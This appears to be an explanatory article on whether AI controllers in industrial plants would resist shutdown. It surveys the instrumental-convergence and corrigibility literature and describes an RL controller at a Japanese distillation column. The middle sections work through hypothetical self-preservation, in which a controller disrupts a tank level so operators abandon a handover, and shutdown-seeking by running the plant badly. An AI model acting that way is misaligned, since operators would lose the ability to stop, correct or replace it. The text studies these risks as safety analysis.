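# Would AI controllers of industrial plants resist being shut down?

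## Industrial controllers, their protections and the ways they are stopped

Refineries, chemical works and power stations run mostly under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and software adjusts valves, heaters and motors to keep them where the operators want them. For decades engineers wrote that software by hand or derived it from a mathematical model of the process. More recently, a few plants have given part of the work to controllers trained in simulation or on operating records.

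One of these AI controllers runs a distillation column at a Japanese synthetic-rubber plant. Its operators can stop the AI and return the column to conventional control, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. According to a well-known argument in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, a system pursuing a goal generally has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. Whether the argument applies to a plant depends on what the controller can sense and change, and on what exactly turns off when an operator stops it.

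### The layers of a controlled plant

The lowest layer consists of field devices, which include sensors that measure the process and valves, pumps and heaters that act on it. Regulatory controllers sit above them, and each holds one measurement at a target value, called the set point. Most are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers. A PID loop on a tank compares the measured level with the set point and moves the outlet valve according to the size of the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The loop responds within seconds and takes no account of the rest of the plant.

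*Understand Advanced Process Control*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), places advanced process control one level up, where software considers several variables together and how each affects a whole process unit. The usual method is model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of how each adjustment affects each measurement. At every step, the controller computes the series of moves with the best predicted result over a future period, makes the first move, takes new measurements and computes again. It normally makes these moves by adjusting the set points of the PID loops below, as *800xA APC*, a product page from the automation supplier ABB, describes.

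Plants pay for this layer because it lets them run closer to their limits. Boder, a consultant with a long career in advanced control, compares it to cruise control in *Switching off*, an article for The Chemical Engineer. A driver whose speed hardly varies can travel at 69 mph under a 70 mph limit. An MPC controller likewise reduces the variation in a variable such as product purity and then shifts the average towards the limit, minute by minute.

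Above these, a supervisory layer chooses set points on economic grounds, weighing production against the use of energy and raw materials. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) gives a timescale of hours to a few days for these decisions. Some engineers instead call the MPC layer supervisory and the economic layer real-time optimisation. Many plants run without one or more of the upper layers.

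Most of this software runs in, or connects to, the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's standard control computers. Operators can use its screens to change a set point, narrow the range within which an upper layer may move, or switch that layer off and run the unit by hand. Boder writes that operators have the final say on most sites.

### Alarms, interlocks and safety instrumented systems

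The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, observes that engineers normally design ordinary control systems to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents, although these systems can cause accidents when they fail. HSE therefore treats protection as a separate subject, with its own equipment and standards.

An alarm tells an operator that the process is leaving its normal range and needs a response. That response is a manual action and open to human error, as AIChE's *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* points out. According to HSE's *Control systems*, the operator typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarm design, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred.

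An interlock is fixed logic that blocks an action under conditions that would make it dangerous. It might keep a feed valve closed while a vent is shut. HSE says the block applies equally to an operator and to the process control system, so it also applies to an AI controller that sends its commands through the same path. Plant staff also use the word for logic that trips a single piece of equipment, such as logic that stops a pump when its supply tank runs low.

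A safety instrumented system detects a dangerous condition and brings the process to a safe state, using its own sensors, logic and final elements, typically valves. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* describes the intended sequence, in which an alarm first alerts the operator to a rising temperature or pressure, and the system acts automatically if the operator cannot deal with it. HSE advises against self-resetting trips unless there is good justification, so a person normally decides whether to restart.

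The protection has to work when the ordinary controls do not, so HSE asks for sufficient independence between the two, including attention to shared power supplies, wiring and maintenance. It also bars designers from claiming that the ordinary controls will fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. The safety analysis of a plant therefore already assumes that the layer containing an AI controller will sometimes fail.

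### Where AI enters, and what it can write to

The most cautious arrangement uses reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller by trial and error with a numerical reward, to adjust the tuning constants of a PID loop, while the loop still moves the valve. *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026), a trade article in Electronic Design, lists this among the most practical industrial uses of RL and calls RL that drives actuators directly "rarely acceptable" in safety-critical settings. Research covers more levels of the control hierarchy. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes RL used to tune PID loops, to run whole batches, and to schedule set points as electricity prices or demand change. In one design it cites, an RL agent sets the economic schedule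 and an MPC system below it enforces the constraints.

The AI on the Japanese column controls outputs directly, which goes further than the trade article's rule of thumb. Control Global reports that it does so within rule-based limits and with the DCS alarms and interlocks still active. Engineers thus decide in advance the few things an AI controller can write to: tuning constants in one plant, set points in another, valve positions in a third. If the plant follows HSE's advice on independence, these do not include the safety instrumented system. An auditor can check this from wiring diagrams and access rights without knowing how the AI learned its task.

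In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and security agencies from six other countries jointly issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance places machine-learning models, mostly predictive ones, at the levels from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and large language models mainly in the business networks above. In most of its plant-level examples, AI detects faults or advises operators. Closed-loop AI control of a process is still less common, and the guidance recommends limiting it where no human is in the loop.

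### Three events that people call shutdown

In everyday speech, shutting down an AI system means that it stops running. In a plant, "shutdown" can mean stopping the controller, replacing it or tripping the plant, and these differ in what stops and what keeps running.

A controller stop disengages the AI controller while the plant keeps operating under fallback control, which may be conventional loops, a rule-based sequence or an operator working by hand. An operator takeover is a controller stop in which an operator disengages the AI during operation and assumes control. In a 2018 statement quoted by 9to5Google, Google said that operators could leave AI control of its data centre cooling at any time, and the site's own rules would take over. CISA asks for a failsafe that returns any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation.

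ABB describes an MPC program on an external server that receives signals showing which PID loops will accept its set points, while a "heartbeat" signal shows the plant's computers that the program is running. In this arrangement, a stop can take effect in the loops, which no longer accept the program's set points. The program may keep computing moves, but they have no effect on the plant.

Controller stops are also routine. Boder says operators switch MPC off because the controller lacks a constraint they care about, its model no longer matches the process, a new shift never received the training, or someone prefers to control the process manually. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, an older article, reports that controllers were in service 86% of the time on average in a survey that Shell reported and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. Operators can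 also disable a controller without switching it off. Boder recalls a refinery where they had gradually tightened the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser had nothing left to adjust.

Engineers can also replace a controller by retraining it, reprogramming it or exchanging it for another. They have ordinary reasons for this too. For example, a unit may run at a different feed rate from the one at which they fitted the model, causing the predictions to drift away from the measurements. A controller that is only stopped can return an hour later with the same objective, but after a replacement the old policy does not return, and the new one may serve a different objective even if production never stops.

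A plant trip shuts down the process. Feed valves close, heaters go off and production stops until someone restarts the unit. An interlock or the safety instrumented system usually triggers the trip automatically, based on the state of the process, regardless of who or what was controlling it. The AI's software may keep running throughout, but it has no process to control.

### How a trained controller counts these events

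An invented example shows why a controller can treat a plant trip and a controller stop quite differently. A controller keeps the level in a tank steady by setting the outlet valve once a minute. It reads the level and the inflow, which together make up the state. Its designers give it a reward of one point for every minute the level stays inside a permitted band. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives a valve position for each state, such as how far to open the valve when the level is high and the inflow is rising.

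Training is a trial-and-error search for the policy that collects the most reward. Nian, Liu and Huang (2020), in *A review On reinforcement learning*, note that training on a complex system may take hundreds of thousands of steps to come close to the best policy, which makes it infeasible on a live plant. Engineers therefore start in a simulator, where the policy can't learn anything the simulator leaves out.

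A valve move affects the level for many minutes, so the immediate reward is a poor guide. The controller needs the value of a state, meaning the total future reward it can expect from there. Nian and colleagues give the standard relation, the Bellman equation:

V(x) = r(x) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, u) V(x′)

Here x is the present state, u the control action and x′ a possible next state. The value V(x) is the reward r(x) now plus the average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities P. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, shrinks the future part at every step. With γ at 0.9, a point due in one minute counts as 0.9 and a point due in two minutes as 0.81. An endless stream of one point a minute is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 points. With γ at 0.99, the same stream is worth 100.

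The horizon is how far ahead the controller counts consequences. Some controllers have a fixed horizon, such as the end of a batch, and count nothing beyond it. With discounting, consequences count less the later they come, which gives a gradual horizon of roughly ten minutes in the first case above and a hundred minutes in the second.

If the tank has a high-level trip, running it fuller earns an extra half point this minute, because a pump downstream works more efficiently, but brings a 1% chance of a plant trip, after which the controller earns nothing more. With γ at 0.99, the risk reduces expected future reward by 0.01 × 0.99 × 100, or 0.99 points, which is more than the half point gained, so the best policy keeps the level down. With γ at 0.9, the reduction is only 0.01 × 0.9 × 10, or 0.09 points, and the best policy runs the tank fuller. Few designers would rely on this trade-off alone.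 They can subtract a large penalty for each trip or impose a constraint, such as the one Bloor and colleagues use, which requires the process to stay within its allowed region with at least a chosen probability. Either way, the designers deliberately build the controller to avoid plant trips.

The same controller can be indifferent to a controller stop. Suppose the simulator contained no operator who ever switched the controller off. Then no reading in the state signals that a stop is near, and during training no valve move made a stop more or less likely and no stop reduced the reward. Two valve positions that differ only in how they might affect the operator's decision have the same value, so the policy has no basis for choosing between them. When the operator presses the button, a PID loop takes over the valve and the level stays in its band. This indifference depends on how the controller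 was trained. If the simulator had ended the reward at every operator takeover, and some valve moves had made takeovers rarer, training would have treated a takeover much as it treats a trip.

This accounting is harder to apply to a language-model agent, a general-purpose language model that plans and acts through software tools over many steps. The tank controller turns two readings into one valve position, and nothing in it represents an operator, a button or the controller itself. A language model has learned from text that includes discussions of switching machines off and replacing them, and it usually receives its objective as an instruction in words. No one can use a discount factor to predict how it will respond to being stopped. It may still have as little access to the plant as the tank controller does. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*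 (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model receives the readings of a simulated column every five minutes and returns two purity targets and a written rationale. Conventional controllers then adjust the column to meet the targets, and the model never operates a valve directly. The same language model would have far more ways to affect attempts to stop it if it had tools to edit control settings, send messages or start other programs.

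## The theoretical argument and the conditions it needs

The idea that a goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on became well known through the example of a chess-playing robot. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) warned that such a robot, built "without special precautions", would resist being turned off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), a restatement on his website, explains the reasoning. The robot picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its utility function scores games of chess. A future in which it is unplugged contains no games and scores very low, so making that future less likely raises an action's expected utility. Preventing the unplugging becomes an instrumental subgoal, useful only as a means to playing chess,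 although no programmer wrote it in.

Omohundro derived other subgoals the same way. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four: becoming more efficient, protecting the goal from change, acquiring resources, and avoiding destruction or shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general claim that very different final goals would lead to the same few subgoals. A plant controller with these subgoals would try to avoid being stopped, and it would try to avoid being replaced in order to protect its goal.

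Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, gave the argument its most quoted form in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In his example, a robot with the objective of fetching coffee understands, if it is intelligent enough, that it will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off-switch becomes part of the task. Russell expects the same of "more or less any definite objective". *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) reproduces the passage and draws attention to the "more or less", because a system whose objective was its own shutdown would have no such reason to disable its off-switch.

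The coffee example also assumes that the robot understands what the switch does and that nobody else will bring the coffee. If a second robot is ready to bring it, and the objective is only that coffee arrives, the first robot loses little by being switched off. Fallback control in a plant is like the second robot, because it can take over when the AI controller is shut down.

In 2015 Soares and colleagues treated the warning as a design problem and called the property they wanted corrigibility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, explains that a corrigible agent does more than obey a shutdown button. It also lets people modify it, repairs the button, and keeps doing these things when it creates other agents or changes itself. The theorems of Soares and colleagues show, roughly, that agents which behave like expected-utility maximisers often have an incentive either to prevent the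 button from being pressed or to cause it to be pressed, depending on which outcome they score higher. Only an exact tie removes both incentives. Thornley's more general theorems suggest that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other.

### What the theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put the informal argument in mathematical form. They use a Markov decision process, a model with a finite list of states, actions that lead from one state to others, and a reward for each state. They ask what the best policy looks like for most reward functions.

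"Most" here means most of the possible ways to assign any given reward function's values to the states. In an invented example, an agent can settle permanently in the "off" state or in either of two working states. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1, which can be assigned in six ways. "Off" receives the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the best policy keeps the agent on. With 99 working states and 100 different rewards, "off" would receive the highest reward in only 1% of the assignments.

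Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this count. Policies that maximise average reward over an unlimited future tend not to end up in any one given state. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so these policies tend to avoid it. They illustrate the result with Pac-Man. With the game's rules of movement fixed, not dying immediately is better under most reward functions, although few of these functions resemble the game's real score.

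The proof assumes that the policy is optimal, that the agent observes the full state, and that there are finitely many states. The paper notes that learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal. The proof also uses average reward, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1, so the distant future counts as much as the present. A companion result holds at every discount factor but needs symmetries between the available options that the paper calls hard to satisfy. The count treats every order of rewards as equally relevant, although the paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the requirement of optimality in 2022. Their result covers any decision rule that a change of objective can redirect from one choice to another. However, *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that such results describe tendencies across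 many objectives and do not establish what any particular agent will do.

The assumption that shutdown is a single state with no exit is awkward for plants. If the controller's reward depends on levels and temperatures, it can keep rising and falling after shutdown, because these keep changing under fallback control. The model fits better where the controller's reward ends at shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. Training does not select goals at random, so a count over all goals may have little bearing on the agents that engineers actually produce. Their example is the video game CoinRun, in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both consistent with the agent's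 behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In the next step of the argument, the agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The shutdown state gives its reward once, while a working state that the agent can keep returning to gives its reward each time. A goal can therefore make shutdown the best choice only if it assigns a larger reward to shutdown than to the recurring state. Swapping the two rewards produces a goal that makes carrying on better. This new goal fits the training record just as well, because the agent saw neither state in training. With *n* such recurring states, each goal that makes shutdown best has *n* counterparts that make carrying on better. Avoiding shutdown is therefore the better choice under at least n/(n+1) of the goals, or at least nine in ten when *n* is nine.

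The discount factor, γ, matters because repeated visits to the recurring state must be worth more, after discounting, than a single visit. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a state and can then remain there, the condition holds once γ exceeds about 0.82. Krakovna and Kramar list their other simplifications: the agent learns a goal, training selects that goal at random from the compatible ones, the states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, and no state from training is reachable from the new situation.

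That last assumption fits CoinRun better than a distillation column, because an operator usually takes over a unit at temperatures and flows the controller has handled many times. Requiring non-negative rewards is also restrictive, since control engineers often score a controller by subtracting points for every deviation from a set point. If such a controller receives a reward of zero once it is stopped, being stopped is the best result it can get.

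### When blocking a stop pays

A single comparison covers all these cases. Let V(on) be the system's value if it stays on and V(stopped) its value if the stop goes ahead, both counted from the same moment and by the objective it actually follows. Let C be what blocking the stop costs by that objective. Blocking pays when

V(on) − V(stopped) > C

This form assumes that the stop is certain unless the system blocks it and that blocking always works. Thornley's model allows for chance. The button is pressed with probability g if the agent leaves it alone, and with a lower probability f if the agent tries to prevent the press. The gain from trying is then (g − f) × (V(on) − V(stopped)), which is compared with C.

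The tank controller from the earlier example earns one point for each minute the level stays in its band. With γ = 0.99, its value is 100 if the level never leaves the band. Suppose the PID loop that would replace it keeps the level in the band 95% of the time. If the objective counts those minutes whichever controller moves the valve, V(stopped) is 95, which is 5 points less than if the tank controller kept running.

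Suppose site rules allow a handover only while the level is steady, and the operator is about to make one. The controller can make the operator abandon the attempt by swinging the level out of its band for three minutes, which loses it 1 + 0.99 + 0.98, or about 2.97 points. Blocking then yields 97.03 points and accepting the handover yields 95, so blocking scores higher. If the swing only reduces the chance of a handover from 80% to 30%, the expected gain from avoiding the handover is 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 points, which is less than the 2.97 lost. A shorter horizon also reduces this gain, to half a point at γ = 0.9 even when blocking is certain to work.

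The result depends heavily on what the reward counts after the stop. If the controller earns points only while it is running, V(stopped) falls from 95 to zero and the difference rises from 5 to 100. The controller would then score higher by keeping the level out of its band for two hours, and losing about 70 points, than by accepting a handover that would barely affect the plant.

The sign can also reverse. Suppose the present controller keeps the level in its band 95% of the time, and engineers have retrained a successor that keeps it there all the time. If the objective counts every minute in the band, whichever controller is running, V(on) is 95 and V(stopped) is 100. Blocking the shutdown would lose 5 points even if the act of blocking lost none. Any action that brought on the replacement and lost fewer than 5 points would raise the score, which is the case Thornley calls shutdown-seeking.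 This would also be a problem for operators, since one way to bring on a replacement is to run the tank badly.

An optimal controller that can make every move the fallback can make never faces this reversal under such an objective, because it could copy the fallback and do at least as well. If it is shut down, it loses whatever advantage it had over the fallback. Trained controllers are seldom optimal, and a successor may have better sensors or a newer model of the process, so in practice a controller may do better or worse than whatever replaces it.

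Replacement is more complicated when the successor has a different objective. A controller that maximises throughput would give a low value to a future under a successor that saves energy, even if the plant ran well. This is an example of the goal protection that Omohundro described. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that changes its goal does not fail to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the old one. Rationality alone would then not require it to protect its goals. Their objection applies less to software that scores future plant states by its present objective, because such software already gives the successor's future a low score when it chooses its next action.

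### Five conditions

The comparison shows what has to be true of a controller before the argument predicts that it will resist a stop.

The REACH condition requires that some action the controller can take affects the stop. In Thornley's terms, f must be lower than g. Access to the control settings or the operator's screens would give a controller direct reach. Indirect reach is easier to overlook. A controller that can only move a valve may still influence a stop if operators decide whether to take over by watching the process, as they do in the tank example. An auditor can therefore start by listing what the software can write to, but should then ask what prompts operators to intervene.

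The representation condition is that the system can tell that a stop is coming and what affects it. A trained policy can meet this condition without a concept of an operator or of itself, as long as some of its measurements change before a stop and it has learned some connection between its moves and what follows. Russell's robot meets the condition because it is assumed to understand that it can fail by being switched off. In a borderline case, a policy acquires a constant habit, such as keeping the level unusually high, that makes stops rarer without responding to any warning. The connection between the habit and fewer stops is then in the training data, and the running controller cannot detect an approaching stop.

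The argument requires the controller to have a stake in staying on, meaning that its objective would be better met if it kept running. An engineer can check this by asking what the reward counts after a shutdown, and how well the fallback control or successor would do by the same measure. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the common intuition that an RL agent in an open-ended game will avoid ending it, because the agent can't affect its reward afterwards. But losing influence doesn't give the agent a stake if its objective would be met equally well without it.

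A controller has a reason to resist a shutdown only if the shutdown affects its objective within its planning horizon. A controller that looks ten minutes ahead gives no weight to a stop that has no effect for the next hour but greatly reduces performance tomorrow. Thornley proves that sufficiently patient agents will accept losses now to influence whether a shutdown button is pressed later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. Many plant tasks require planning far ahead, so engineers cannot always shorten the horizon without making the controller worse at its job.

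The selection condition is met if training rewarded resisting shutdown or if the system can work out how to resist while running. The tank controller meets it only if its simulator included takeovers that it could influence and that reduced its reward. Research on safe interruptibility has shown that certain learning algorithms can avoid this by keeping interruptions from biasing what they learn. An MPC program searches for good moves while it runs, but only within its process model, so if the model leaves out shutdown, the program cannot find a way to block it. A language-model agent may be able to work out how to block a shutdown, and researchers have begun to test how such agents respond to being stopped.

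REACH, STAKE and HORIZON together give a system an incentive to block shutdown, provided it would gain more than it would lose by doing so. REPRESENTATION and SELECTION determine whether the system acts on that incentive. The argument holds only if all five conditions are met, so it no longer applies if engineers reliably remove any one. They would still have to test the stop itself, because a frozen program that keeps sending old set points can delay a takeover without having any incentive to do so.

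### Disputes over the argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that machines will not have a drive to preserve themselves unless someone builds it in. In his view, evolution gave animals a survival instinct, and people wrongly project it onto software. Turner and colleagues cite a 2019 article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador among the works that explain such fears as anthropomorphism. Russell answers, in the coffee passage from the same year, that a machine can try to stay on without a survival instinct. The objective of fetching coffee creates the subgoal of staying on, just as it creates the subgoal of finding the kitchen.

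An experiment that Conitzer cites supports Russell on the narrow point that agents can learn to avoid dying without being given a survival instinct. Burda and colleagues trained game-playing agents to be curious by rewarding them for encountering the unfamiliar. The agents learned to avoid dying even where death only returned them to the start, because the start had become too familiar to earn much reward. But they had played many games in which their moves led to death, whereas a plant controller trained without takeovers has no such experience of its actions leading to a stop. LeCun is right about that controller, because it has neither a survival instinct nor the training needed to produce a substitute.

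*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, makes the related argument that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its programmers gave it to search. More computing power will make the program search that space better, but will not lead it to consider the wall socket. This objection to Omohundro's example is sound if the robot contains an ordinary chess program, which lacks REACH and REPRESENTATION. It is weaker for software whose search space includes files, messages and other programs, and the post itself raises the case of algorithms with a wider space.

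Thornley, who takes the shutdown problem seriously, makes a similar concession about MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people can shut it down and cannot stop them, so it "doesn't matter what (if anything) MuZero wants". To simplify slightly, whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. Thornley contrasts it with an agent that knows about its off-switch and can interfere with it, for instance by disabling the switch, making threats or copying itself to another server. A narrow plant controller resembles MuZero, however well it performs, as long as its outputs cannot influence whether it is shut down. The comparison weakens if operators rely on its readings or explanations when they decide whether to intervene.

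Turner later challenged his own line of work in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward strengthens some behaviours during training, but the finished policy need not pursue it. For example, the tank controller's software does not have to calculate a reward once training is over. An engineer who finds a shutdown incentive in the reward function has therefore not yet shown that the controller will act on it.

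Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge the problem, and their first assumption is that the agent learns a goal. But resistance does not always require a learned goal. If certain valve moves earned more reward in training by delaying takeovers, training would have strengthened them, and they could persist as a habit in a policy with no goal. Turner's objection is a reason to look at the training record and the controller's behaviour as well as its reward function.

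Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also criticises the theorems. He mainly disputes the larger claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, which does not follow from a result about avoiding shutdown. Two of his arguments also affect the shutdown result. The first replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might only count sheep. By Turner and colleagues' method of counting, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. Yet a sophisticated agent would probably regard Dreamland as much the same as being off. If so, the number of states each option leads to reveals little about which one the agent will choose.

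Thorstad's other argument concerns the reshuffled rewards. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down. Most ways of redistributing those numbers would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. The number of such redistributions would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, which Thorstad doubts for capable systems with reasonable training. He accepts that training can instil the wrong goal, as CoinRun shows, but considers such examples too simple to support predictions of catastrophe. If a controller has a written reward function, engineers can estimate V(on) and V(stopped) directly instead of counting redistributions. They may still have specified the reward badly, which is the risk Turner and colleagues emphasise.

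In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to favour either, and Gallow finds no better than even odds that it will choose to promote its own survival. This result leaves out much of the original argument, because staying on matters mainly for what the agent can do later. For sequences of choices, Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices open. He cautions that this is different from a bias towards survival, although the two may favour the same action in a particular decision.

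Gallow also distinguishes between whether something is worth having and whether it is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he does not try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, an agent sent out for milk would only delay getting it by stopping to gather resources. This objection enters the blocking inequality as C. A controller can gain a lot by staying on and still do better to accept a shutdown, if it can only prevent the shutdown by disrupting the process it is rewarded for keeping steady.

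## A reinforcement-learning controller on a distillation column

The distillation column at ENEOS Materials' rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, is a good first case for these conditions. A reinforcement-learning policy built by Yokogawa, a Japanese automation supplier, has directly moved two of the column's valves for more than four years, and the companies involved have described its training, its limits and the operators' power to stop it. ENEOS Materials' rubber business was part of JSR Corporation until April 2022.

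The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid level has to stay steady because fluctuations harm the product. The column should also be heated with as much waste heat as possible, so that it needs less steam. Rain and snow make both harder by suddenly changing the air temperature. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they had tried and failed to automate the two valves with the distributed control system (DCS) and advanced process control. So operators set them by hand, about every 15 minutes according to Control Global. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project in 2026, said the company had looked for this kind of job and did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked.

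This choice affects what happens when someone stops the AI. On many units a conventional control loop would take over. Here the staff say they can "simply stop the AI" and return to normal DCS operation. For these two valves, that presumably means an operator again enters a new setting every 15 minutes, which works only if the operators have kept the skill.

### From the simulator to routine use

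The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Engineers built a simulator of the column from design information and plant data, and trained the AI in it. Yokogawa (2022) lists the checks that followed. The engineers first used past operating records to check whether the AI's control was stable and how it responded to problems. They then used live readings to check stability, product quality, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the valve settings it proposed. If they could not explain the model's behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training.

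For the next six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The AI could not move a valve directly in this period, so an operator could stop it by ignoring it.

It then controlled the valves itself for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies report that all the product met its specification and that no operator took over. But one of the plant staff remembers several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of.

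The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had been in routine production for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems.

All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Yokogawa sells the software and also sponsored Control Global's coverage of Sakura's talk. The best-known figure is a 40% cut in steam and the related carbon dioxide. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, the baseline is only the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, applies the same 40% to the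 column's total steam consumption.

The accounts also differ on whether engineers replaced the model during the first year. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. According to Yokogawa's later case story, a new, more stable version started work in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. Perhaps Yokogawa counts a refined version as the same model. If the case story is right, the staff had already replaced the model once and were preparing to do so again when they spoke to Yokogawa. They said they would go back to the current model if the new one did not work.

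### How the algorithm learns

The AI uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. It grew out of KDPP, an algorithm for robots with many moving joints. *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a test of KDPP on a training rig with three water tanks and gives details missing from the announcements about the column.

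In the rig, a pump lifts water to the top tank, from which it runs down through the middle tank to the bottom one. The task is to hold the bottom tank at 30% full by moving a valve that feeds the top tank. This is awkward by hand because each valve move takes time to reach the bottom. The state consists of six readings: the three tank levels, two flows and the valve position. At each step the program chooses one of five actions, which change the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points. The reward is

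R = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

A level of exactly 30% earns 3 points, a level of 20% earns 2 and an empty tank earns nothing. Only the level counts.

Each trial began with the bottom tank empty and lasted 200 steps of two seconds. The program updated its policy after every trial and stopped learning after 30 trials, about four hours in all. Takami and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times. When the program took readings once per step, it never held the level steady. When it took them four times per step, it settled the level in 82 seconds, while a PID loop took 208 seconds. It had learned to open the valve fully at the start and begin closing it before the water reached the target. The PID loop ended closer to the target, with an average level of 29.96%, compared with 31.36% for the program.

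Thirty trials of 200 steps make 6,000 steps, whereas reinforcement learning on a complex system can need hundreds of thousands. Part of the saving comes from the way the algorithm updates its policy. It estimates Q(x, u), the value of making move u in state x and acting well afterwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. A greedy method would switch at once to the move with the highest estimate. Dynamic policy programming charges a penalty for changing the policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If the penalty has weight σ and nothing else enters the calculation, the best new policy is

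π_new(u | x) ∝ π_old(u | x) × exp(Q(x, u) / σ)

Suppose the old policy is equally likely to open the valve a little or leave it alone, and the latest estimate makes opening worth half a point more. With σ = 1, the odds of opening move from 1:1 to about 1.65:1, so the chance of opening rises from 50% to 62%. With σ = 0.1, the odds become about 148:1, so a single estimate raises the chance above 99%. Under the heavier penalty (σ = 1), a misleading trial does little harm and the next trial can correct it, while several trials that agree still add up, because each multiplies the odds in the same direction.

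*Cautious Policy Programming* (Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara, 2021) similarly explains how the penalty benefits this family of algorithms. The penalty makes the policy depend on an average of all past value estimates, which is more robust than relying on the latest one, and helps the algorithm make better use of each sample. The paper also says that the penalty does not guarantee improvement at every update. The policy can still get worse partway through learning, which is a good reason to let it learn in a simulator.

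The "kernel" in the name is a measure of similarity between states. The program uses it to estimate the value of a state it has never visited from similar ones it has, so it learns about many states from a single trial. The "factorial" part breaks the joint choice of actions into smaller ones. This helps because two valves with five moves each give 25 combinations, but ten such valves give almost ten million. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, tested a variant with a faster kernel calculation on a commercial simulator of a whole chemical plant. It learned a stable policy that raised output, and it performed comparably to an advanced model-based controller. Donepudi and colleagues report stable control of simulated distillation within about 30 learning iterations. In a comment published by Yokogawa (2023),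 Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor behind the algorithm, says the reduction in trials made a commercial product possible.

The companies have been much less specific about the column. Their announcements and Sakura's talk list the aims of a steady level, good product and maximum use of waste heat, but give no reward formula, weights or discount factor. Takami and colleagues give no value for the discount factor γ even for the water tanks. Matsubara says only that the reward for the column incorporates knowledge of process control. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant interviewed by Purdum (2025) in *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes*, says the algorithm is rewarded for moving towards the desired outcome and penalised for moving away from it, with boundaries set for the control parameters.

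### Several controllers at a gas plant

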